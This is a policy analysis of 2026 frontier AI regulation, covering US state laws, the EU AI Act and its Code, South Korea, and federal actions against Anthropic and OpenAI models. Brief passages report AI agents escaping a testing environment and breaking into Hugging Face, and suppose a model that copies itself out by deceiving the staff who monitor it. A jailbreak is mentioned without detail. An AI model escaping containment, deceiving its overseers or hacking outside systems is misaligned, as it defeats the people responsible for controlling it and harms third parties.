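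Companies sometimes act before a law requires them to. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, found that staff often use expected regulation to persuade their employers to invest in responsible AI work. This works particularly well in companies with established legal and compliance departments. The research covers industry in general, but it suggests that a credible plan to legislate can achieve part of what an early law would. It also suggests that managers would stop believing staff who repeatedly warned of regulation that didn't arrive.

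### Would a law protect careful companies?

Suppose two rival developers are about to release similar models, and proper testing would take each of them another two months. If both test, neither falls behind, but if only one does, the other has two months to win its customers. Both companies might prefer that they both test, yet each has a reason to skip testing. A law that requires the tests removes that reason if the penalty is larger than the profit from a two-month lead.

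The UK government accepted much of this even though it argued for waiting. It said intense competition made it important to watch whether companies kept their voluntary commitments, and that a voluntary approach would become much harder to manage if more firms built highly capable systems. OpenAI expects the pressure to grow as AI speeds up AI research.

The weak point is that a law binds only the companies a government can enforce it against. A government can set conditions for any foreign developer that sells in its market, but it has much less control over a model that anyone can download. If enforcement is poor, the law may even make matters worse, because only careful companies will pay to comply. OpenAI's proposal would add some commercial pressure by barring federal agencies from using frontier models that haven't had a recognised safety evaluation. This would also affect foreign developers,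 but only in sales to the government.

Ball proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. This might attract companies that fear being sued, but a company that thought such lawsuits unlikely could stay out and release its models sooner, so the scheme only partly solves the problem of undercutting.

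Some opponents of regulation reject the comparison because they think caution itself does harm. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths. If AI will soon cure diseases, a two-month delay would do serious harm, and supporters of early rules sometimes give that harm too little attention. It has to be weighed against the chance that the tests prevent a disaster, which nobody can estimate well.

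*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the assumption that regulation must sacrifice innovation. It cites research on environmental rules, including the Porter hypothesis that well-designed standards can prompt innovations worth more than the cost of compliance. This shows that the sacrifice isn't inevitable, but the evidence about AI is thinner. One survey that the paper presents as early data on AI regulation is about digital assets, where 57% of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main catalyst for growth.

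### OpenAI's blueprint and its critics

OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June 2026. It calls its approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states try out laws first and Congress then adopts the common core for the whole country. Under the proposed federal law, developers would have to:

- evaluate their models for severe risks and apply safeguards
- publish safety frameworks and reports
- report critical incidents
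- protect unreleased models from theft
- protect whistleblowers

Large developers would also pay for an independent audit every year. The federal law would preempt state laws on the same risks, and OpenAI says this would combine strong safeguards with regulatory certainty.

OpenAI also wants Congress to make CAISI, the US testing institute, permanent. Once the institute was ready, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. If the institute missed the statutory deadline for an evaluation, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

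In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen also argued that some chief executives want regulatory barriers because these would protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors. OpenAI can afford an annual audit more easily than a small rival could. In its blueprint, OpenAI tries to answer the charge by applying the heaviest duties to the most capable systems, and it says a framework should "reduce risk without locking today's industry structure into law". If Congress followed this approach, a start-up would face few of these costs until it became a major developer. OpenAI also opposes blanket safe harbours from liability, which a company that wanted only protection would presumably have requested.

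The blueprint is more open to the complaint that clear rules without adequate standards protect companies more than the public. *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), from the US groups Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, also called for bright-line rules, but it would make companies prove that their systems aren't harmful. OpenAI would have a developer explain why the remaining risks are "appropriately managed" and then decide for itself whether to release the model. Preemption makes the strength of these requirements more important, because a state that found them too weak could no longer impose stronger ones for the same risks.

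The deadline for government testing would also put more of the risk of underfunding on the public than on developers. A developer would know by what date it could release a model, even if Congress underfunded the institute, but the public would get the evaluation only if the institute had enough staff and computing power to finish in time.

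## What the frontier AI laws in force make predictable

Frontier developers can already learn some of their duties from state and foreign laws, without waiting for Congress. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since the start of 2026. New York's RAISE Act, finalized by the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, takes effect the same day, but its two heaviest duties start a year later. The EU's AI Act has had rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, and South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026.

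The duties in the EU's AI Act are broadly worded, so independent experts wrote detailed measures, which became the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing the Code or by other means.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Incident deadline | Outside audit | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
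| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California, plus a disclosure statement and fees | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
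| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California, plus a disclosure statement and fees | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
| EU, AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Evaluate models; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | None in the Act; the Code requires outside evaluation, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement 2 August 2026 |
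| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 operations, plus conditions on how advanced and risky the system is | Assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life; monitor and respond to incidents; send the results to the ministry | No fixed number of days | None | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines |

The three state laws share most of their definitions word for word. Each addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

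A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must still publish a short report on each model and tell the state about serious incidents. But the main penalty clause in each of the three laws names only large developers, so it is unclear what would happen to a smaller developer that ignored these duties.

### Safety frameworks without a standard

SB 53 requires a large developer to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that apply at those thresholds, and the protection of unreleased models from theft. A company's lawyers can easily check whether the document covers all ten. But the statute doesn't specify how low the thresholds must be or how strong the safeguards must be. According to an analysis for the California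 State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

One developer could promise extra safeguards once its model doubles a novice's success rate at a laboratory task relevant to biological weapons, while a competitor promises them only once a novice could use its model to build a whole weapon. Both comply because both have defined a threshold, but the competitor may release a far more dangerous model without those safeguards.

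The duty to follow the framework has some force, because a company that breaks its own published promise can face a penalty of up to $1 million. But that also gives its lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. A company can also loosen a promise without an official's approval, though it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. New York's law requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten subjects, but doesn't define how much detail is enough.

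Illinois's audit won't solve this problem, because an auditor could truthfully find that a company had fully followed a weak framework. From 2028, an independent auditor must report every year on whether a large developer has substantially complied with the Act's transparency requirements, and on its internal controls.

Some evidence suggests that the frameworks are weak. The group SaferAI rated companies' risk management, and the best company scored 34%, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A company with that score could still comply fully with the state laws.

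Leaving the contents open is still reasonable for now, because legislators can require disclosure before they know enough to set limits on risk. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandated transparency the right starting point.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California is implementing SB 53, similarly argues that the law relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies verify their claims. The study found that much of the verification system still has to be built. In November 2026, more than a year after the governor signed the law, it still treated three basic choices as open: which companies the policy should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort information about incidents. It concluded that California needs stronger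 capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

What developers must do in practice to comply could therefore change without any change to the statute. The study may help predict how, because one of its writers, Michael Chen, now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has moved to Anthropic.

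The EU's Code is much more specific. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, turned it into a template for a safety framework. The template calls for reproducible evaluations, open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, safety margins, and a log of every change to the framework. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, signatories must guard against insider theft by running background checks on people with access to unreleased models and training staff to recognise insider threats. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described this part of the Code as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Signatories must still judge how large an "appropriate" safety margin is.

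South Korea's Act is closer to the EU's in that it requires the developer to assess and reduce risks, rather than describe how it approaches them. The developer must also send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

### A theft in January 2027

The differences between these laws are easier to see in a hypothetical case. A developer has $600 million in annual revenue and spends $700 million on AI. It used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that it offers in all five jurisdictions. At 9 am on Monday 11 January 2027, it discovers that hackers have copied the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

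The model is at twice the three states' threshold and 20 times the EU's. It is well above South Korea's, so the Korean Act applies if the model meets the decree's other conditions. The developer's revenue makes it a "large frontier developer" in all three states. Its AI spending makes no difference under any of the five laws, but would matter under the FRONTIER Act, the pending federal bill with a spending test.

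None of the three states requires the developer to report the theft, because nobody has been hurt yet. Each lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report, and unauthorised access to model weights is one of them only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either. It covers a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so a theft that has injured nobody falls outside it, however dangerous the thieves are. The state can't easily treat the lost weights as the damage. The laws count intangible property, but the loss would have to exceed $1 billion and result from something the model did, and in this case human hackers stole the weights.

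The EU is the exception. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, so the developer must send the AI Office an initial report by 16 January. It must then send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

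A developer that hasn't signed the Code has less certainty. The AI Act requires it to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Act's own definition of a serious incident covers harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment. The developer could argue that a theft alone has caused none of these harms.

Now suppose the thieves use the model to attack a hospital's computers and a patient is seriously injured. The developer learns of the injury and its connection to the model at 9 am on Monday 25 January.

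| Whom the developer must tell | After the theft | After it learns of the injury |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | No report required | By 9 February |
| The RAISE office in New York's Department of Financial Services | No report required | By 9 am on 28 January |
| Illinois's emergency management agency and Attorney General | No report required | By 9 am on 28 January |
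| The EU's AI Office, if the developer has signed the Code | By 16 January | By 9 February |
| South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT | No fixed deadline in the AI Basic Act | No fixed deadline in the AI Basic Act |

If further attacks on patients seem imminent, the state laws also require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority by 9 am on 26 January. All the American dates hold only if the theft "resulted in" the injury. A court would probably find that it did, but the developer might have to trace an attack by strangers back to its own model before it could be sure.

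The company's own framework could change the outcome. If the company promised in it to notify the authorities of any theft, failing to do so would breach California's and New York's laws, but not Illinois's, where the duty to have a framework doesn't start until 2028. A more cautious company can therefore have greater legal duties than a less cautious one after the same theft.

Whether the developer must report also depends on who took the weights. If the model had copied itself out of the company's computers by deceiving the staff who monitored it, the developer might have to report this to all three states even if no one was injured. Another kind of critical safety incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

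The California Legislature also defined "critical safety incident" twice in the same act. The whistleblower section uses a wider definition, which includes a theft of weights that causes "damage to, or loss of, property", and this helps determine which employees are protected. An engineer who believes that such a theft has created a catastrophic danger could therefore lawfully tell the Attorney General about it, even where the company is allowed to keep it quiet.

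A real incident in July 2026 had a similar result. OpenAI agents got out of a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said this didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, argued that the governor should not have vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill, in 2024. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

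GovAI, a research organisation, recommends requiring developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. "Near miss" is a vaguer term than "death or bodily injury", so the duty would be harder to predict unless the law listed examples. The list could include any theft of a frontier model's weights, which would be clearer than the present rule because the developer wouldn't have to find out whether anyone had been hurt.

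Sending the report may lead to little further action. LaRoche's *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026) points out that the state laws don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence a developer must keep. GovAI similarly criticizes the EU for not requiring an independent investigation.

### Who decides whether the developer complied

Under California's SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and a court decides the case. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports but doesn't approve frameworks, and the law gives a company no procedure for asking in advance whether its thresholds are acceptable. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's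 suspicions. A company might like the light supervision, but it may not learn how the state interprets the law until the state sues it.

New York will have a dedicated office, funded by developers' fees. The office can make regulations, so it could explain what "in detail" means before any developer misinterprets it. It can also add reporting requirements. Developers therefore have a better chance of getting a clear answer about what the law requires in New York than in California, but they can be less sure that the answer will stay the same.

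In Illinois, a private auditor is the first to judge whether a company has complied. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but can't make payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act refers auditors to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few exist for frontier AI safety. The Act also doesn't make a favourable audit a defence, so the Attorney General could still sue a company that passed.

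In the EU, the Commission judges compliance through its AI Office, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the Dutch law firm AKD, argues that signing the Code brings "more legal certainty" than other ways of complying. This is probably true, since signatories know which measures the Commission will look for. But the Code's stated objectives, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, include a warning that following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

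South Korea's system is the most lenient. When a developer breaches the safety duties, the ministry first orders it to correct the problem and fines it only if it disobeys. The developer therefore learns how the ministry interprets the law before it can be fined.

The penalty for a wrong guess also varies widely. For a company with $600 million in annual revenue, the highest penalty for a first violation in any of the three states is about $1 million, or 0.17% of revenue. The EU's maximum is about $18 million, or 3%, and South Korea's is about $20,000.

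### How long the duties will last

New York's RAISE Act changed substantially before it took effect. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed too high a risk. The governor reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The compromise used much of California's wording and removed the prohibition. It also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, and moved the effective date from 90 days after signature to January 2027.

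A developer that began preparing in June 2025 would have prepared for a stricter law than the one it got. That is less harmful than getting a stricter law than expected, but it rewards companies that wait, as in the earlier investment example.

California has made future changes somewhat easier to foresee. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would cover it, and whether an outsider could verify this. The legislature then decides, so a company should get some warning before a threshold changes. All three states also allow officials to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of their own incident reporting requirements. Congress could go further and preempt the state laws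 altogether.

The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, is a harder test of the law's stability. Companies that build or use "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, had been preparing for duties that would start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus took effect six days earlier, on 27 July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. Businesses had known about the plan for months, but the original date bound them until the amendments became law.

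The Omnibus didn't postpone the duties for general-purpose models. These have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) had given both dates a year earlier. It lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the measures the Commission can take. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

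The EU therefore kept its timetable for frontier developers while abandoning it for businesses further down the supply chain. One likely reason is that the general-purpose rules had a finished Code, whereas the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. But the Commission published the Code only about three weeks before the duties began, and companies managed mainly because they had another year before enforcement. A developer judging whether a future EU date will hold should probably check whether the supporting documents are ready.

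### Patchwork or common template?

Lawyers have described the three state laws in opposite ways. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) wrote that Illinois was adding to "an emerging patchwork of state-specific AI laws", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) described the three states as using "the same core regulatory template".

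CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals for frontier AI developers, including six state bills, the EU's Code of Practice and the voluntary commitments from the Seoul summit. It found four measures in all of them: a safety framework, publication of that framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. CSIS attributes this similarity to the same companies, researchers and campaigners taking part in each negotiation, and to a "lock-in effect" after California passed a version that industry could accept.

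The remaining differences between the three states rarely conflict. A company that writes one framework detailed enough for New York, reports every critical safety incident within 72 hours, and arranges one audit for Illinois would also meet most of California's requirements. It would still have to file separate disclosure statements in New York and Illinois, renew them on different schedules, and send its incident reports to several offices. This is a small burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The audit will probably cost much more, but that cost comes from Illinois's requirement rather than from disagreement between the states.

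Small differences can still lead to mistakes. CSIS gives Illinois's usual reporting period as 15 days, but the enacted law sets it at 72 hours. A developer that relied on the CSIS comparison could miss the deadline by 12 days. The three attorneys general may also interpret identical words differently, and New York's office may add requirements that the other states lack.

Some of the largest developers seem to think the burden is tolerable. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. They may have hoped that a third similar law would encourage Congress to adopt the same template. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so their template is already close to a national one in practice.

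The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is stronger when it covers AI legislation as a whole. States have introduced hundreds of bills on many subjects, and a business that uses AI for hiring or insurance may well face rules that differ from state to state. But the number of those bills is poor evidence of what it costs to comply with three frontier safety laws that share most of their text. CSIS compared what the rules require but didn't measure what companies spend on compliance, so the cost of the remaining differences is unknown.

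The gap between the American states and the EU is much wider. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and its Code also covers risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations and about 15 between 10^25 and 10^26, according to CSIS. The EU's heaviest duties would apply to all of them, but the state laws would apply only to the three above 10^26. The real numbers are probably higher, because many developers don't publish how much computation they use.

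As the bills converged, they also tended to lose their most demanding provisions. CSIS describes the shared measures as the minimum that everyone involved could accept. California dropped compulsory outside evaluation from SB 53, and New York dropped its ban on releasing high-risk models. The other states also copied California's omissions, so a developer whose frontier model is stolen does not have to tell any of the three states.

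## Federal control of US models without a frontier AI statute

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but in June 2026 federal officials strongly influenced which American models people could use. A letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models for 18 days, and a request from the White House led OpenAI to delay the general release of GPT-5.6. By the end of September the government had turned to a voluntary accord under which companies police themselves.

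| Step (2026) | Who acted | What they asked for | Legal authority over developers | Criteria | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | President Trump | Early government access to the most capable models, for up to 30 days | None; voluntary | A classified test of cyber capability | The order creates no right to sue |
| Letter to Anthropic, 12 June | Commerce Department | A licence before any foreign national uses Mythos 5 or Fable 5 | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and export regulations | None public | Very narrow |
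| Request to OpenAI, June | Two White House offices | Release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners only | None; voluntary, according to the White House | None public | No formal decision to appeal |
| Accord, 29 September | President Trump and six companies | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | None; voluntary | Companies are to develop standards together | No formal decision to appeal |

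### The June order

Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on 21 May but cancelled the event because he disliked the text, according to Fortune (2026). An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access to new models before their release. The version he signed on 2 June asks for about a month, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model under development qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials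 to choose "trusted partners" who get it early.

The 30 days end when those partners receive the model, and the order doesn't limit how long they may have it before the public does. A participating developer therefore can't work out its launch date from the order. It also has to ask to find out whether its model is covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model, and that the scheme could have gaps if major developers declined to join.

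The order also says that "nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory licence for new models. A White House official later cited this clause as a bar on any mandatory federal licensing, but it only stops agencies from using that section to create a licence. Another section preserves every power agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

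### The letter to Anthropic

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

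The department relied on export control law. Under its rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation would need, as Lawfare explains. It had used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

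According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*, the letter cites the 2018 Act's section on emerging and foundational technologies and a regulation on military-intelligence users abroad. Lawfare thought the export rules offered "at least a facially plausible legal framework". An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog was more doubtful, because customers receive a model's outputs while the letter targeted the models themselves, and because the department has previously said that merely potential access to technology is not a "release". The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, which left the argument unsettled.

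It is still unclear what Anthropic did wrong. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. It said the government had given only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, something OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government didn't publish its own account, so outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's.

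Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, defended the decision in remarks reported by S&P Global, saying it rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department and pointed to CAISI, the testing institute. He also said that an "is informed" letter doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

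Anthropic could have applied for a licence, but it had little chance of a quick hearing in court. The 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies, so a company challenging one mostly has to argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers.

Anthropic negotiated instead. On 26 June, officials let some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Four days later they lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, according to a letter seen by Reuters (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

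Anthropic also added filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks, but they sent some routine coding to an older model as well. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials, so the settlement would give other developers little guidance on how to avoid the same treatment. Anthropic had to cooperate to stay on the market, although the June order calls such cooperation voluntary.

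### The request to OpenAI

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the science and technology policy office, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which the company had been showing to officials for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Its source said the request was made because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

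On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to a small group of customers. It had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer or limit the group to around 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes the process as OpenAI sharing names and the government giving feedback. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* notes that the criteria for choosing customers were unclear.

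The government was evidently applying a standard other than OpenAI's own safety framework, which gave the company no reason to hold the model back. OpenAI said that the strongest version, Sol, had not reached the framework's "critical" level for cyber capability. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol had found the beginnings of an exploit but hadn't produced a working one.

CAISI did further testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved the release, but a White House official denied it. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies.

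### Was it a licensing scheme?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the two June interventions created a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had already described an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules.

The documents support part of this description. Anthropic needed a licence for 18 days, although it was an export licence and didn't formally cover American customers. Lutnick wrote afterwards that the department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which is the language of a licensing authority. OpenAI's case is weaker evidence. OpenAI confirmed in its announcement that it limited the preview at the government's request, but there is no public order, and the company called its cooperation voluntary.

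The request to OpenAI was voluntary only in a loose sense. It came less than two weeks after Anthropic had lost its best models, and OpenAI could reasonably have suspected that a refusal might bring a similar letter. The evidence covers only two companies in one month, which is too little to establish a scheme that applies to developers generally. Meta and SpaceX's AI division both released updated models in the same week as GPT-5.6, apparently without any such restriction. The government showed that it could stop a release when it wanted to, and other developers were left to guess when it would do so again.

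### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump's "super intelligence" order of 29 September changed only the government's terminology and gave developers no new duties. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a more substantive accord the same day.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

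1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it hacks other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the rest and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

None of these layers involves a government test. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and according to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

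The accord gives a fairly clear outline of a good internal safety system, but it doesn't establish whether a company with all four layers would avoid a letter like the one Anthropic received. The Commerce Department still has the export powers it used in June.

Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that the director of national intelligence leads the group and that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The announcement can't give the group new legal power over companies, so it depends on the powers its members' departments already hold. But the group does change whom a developer needs to persuade, because the order didn't mention the director of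 national intelligence, although the Treasury was already among the agencies in charge of the June framework.

### The case for discretion

Officials sometimes have to act quickly, such as when a foreign intelligence service can use a model to find flaws in the software that runs a power grid. A new federal regulation usually takes months, while the letter to Anthropic took effect the same evening.

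Some of the evidence may also have to stay secret. A published cyber benchmark would show hostile governments which attacks American agencies fear most, and would let a developer train its model to score just under the threshold. One reported aim of the GPT-5.6 preview was to let intelligence agencies find threats before hostile governments and criminals got access to the model.

Discretion also lets officials respond to surprises better than a statute would. Legislators can't list in advance every ability a model might have or every jailbreak someone might discover after its release. The talks with OpenAI may have improved GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He also called the government's technical abilities impressive. His statements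 are modest evidence, because he will need the same officials' goodwill for the next release.

### The case against it

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic had said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks probably wasn't possible, and it argued that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. Presumably the government didn't intend that, but it never said which jailbreaks were serious enough to require withdrawal, so developers couldn't know what standard to meet.

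Secret criteria also make unequal treatment hard to detect. OpenAI got a request before launch and Anthropic got a legal order afterwards, although officials reportedly thought the models had similar abilities. The timing may justify the difference, since officials can't ask a company to delay a model already on sale. But earlier in the year the government had tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", an attempt that Lawfare calls legally dubious. Without published reasons, neither Anthropic nor anyone else can rule out that the earlier dispute influenced the June decision.

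The need to act fast and to keep some evidence secret is a strong argument for discretion, but it does not justify having no review afterwards. Officials could suspend a model at once and give the developer reasons within a few days, and a judge could examine classified evidence in private, as US courts already do in some national security cases. Some pending federal bills would write emergency powers into statute. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". ARI also asks for a defined procedure, and even the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) said the episode strengthened the case for Congress to act.

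### Lawsuits and subpoenas after the event

Developers also face uncertainty about how general laws will be applied to them after the fact. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

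The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. This is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and nobody yet knows how it applies to a model that escapes from a test. Companies can more easily predict what counts as deceptive, because they can compare what they say with what they do.

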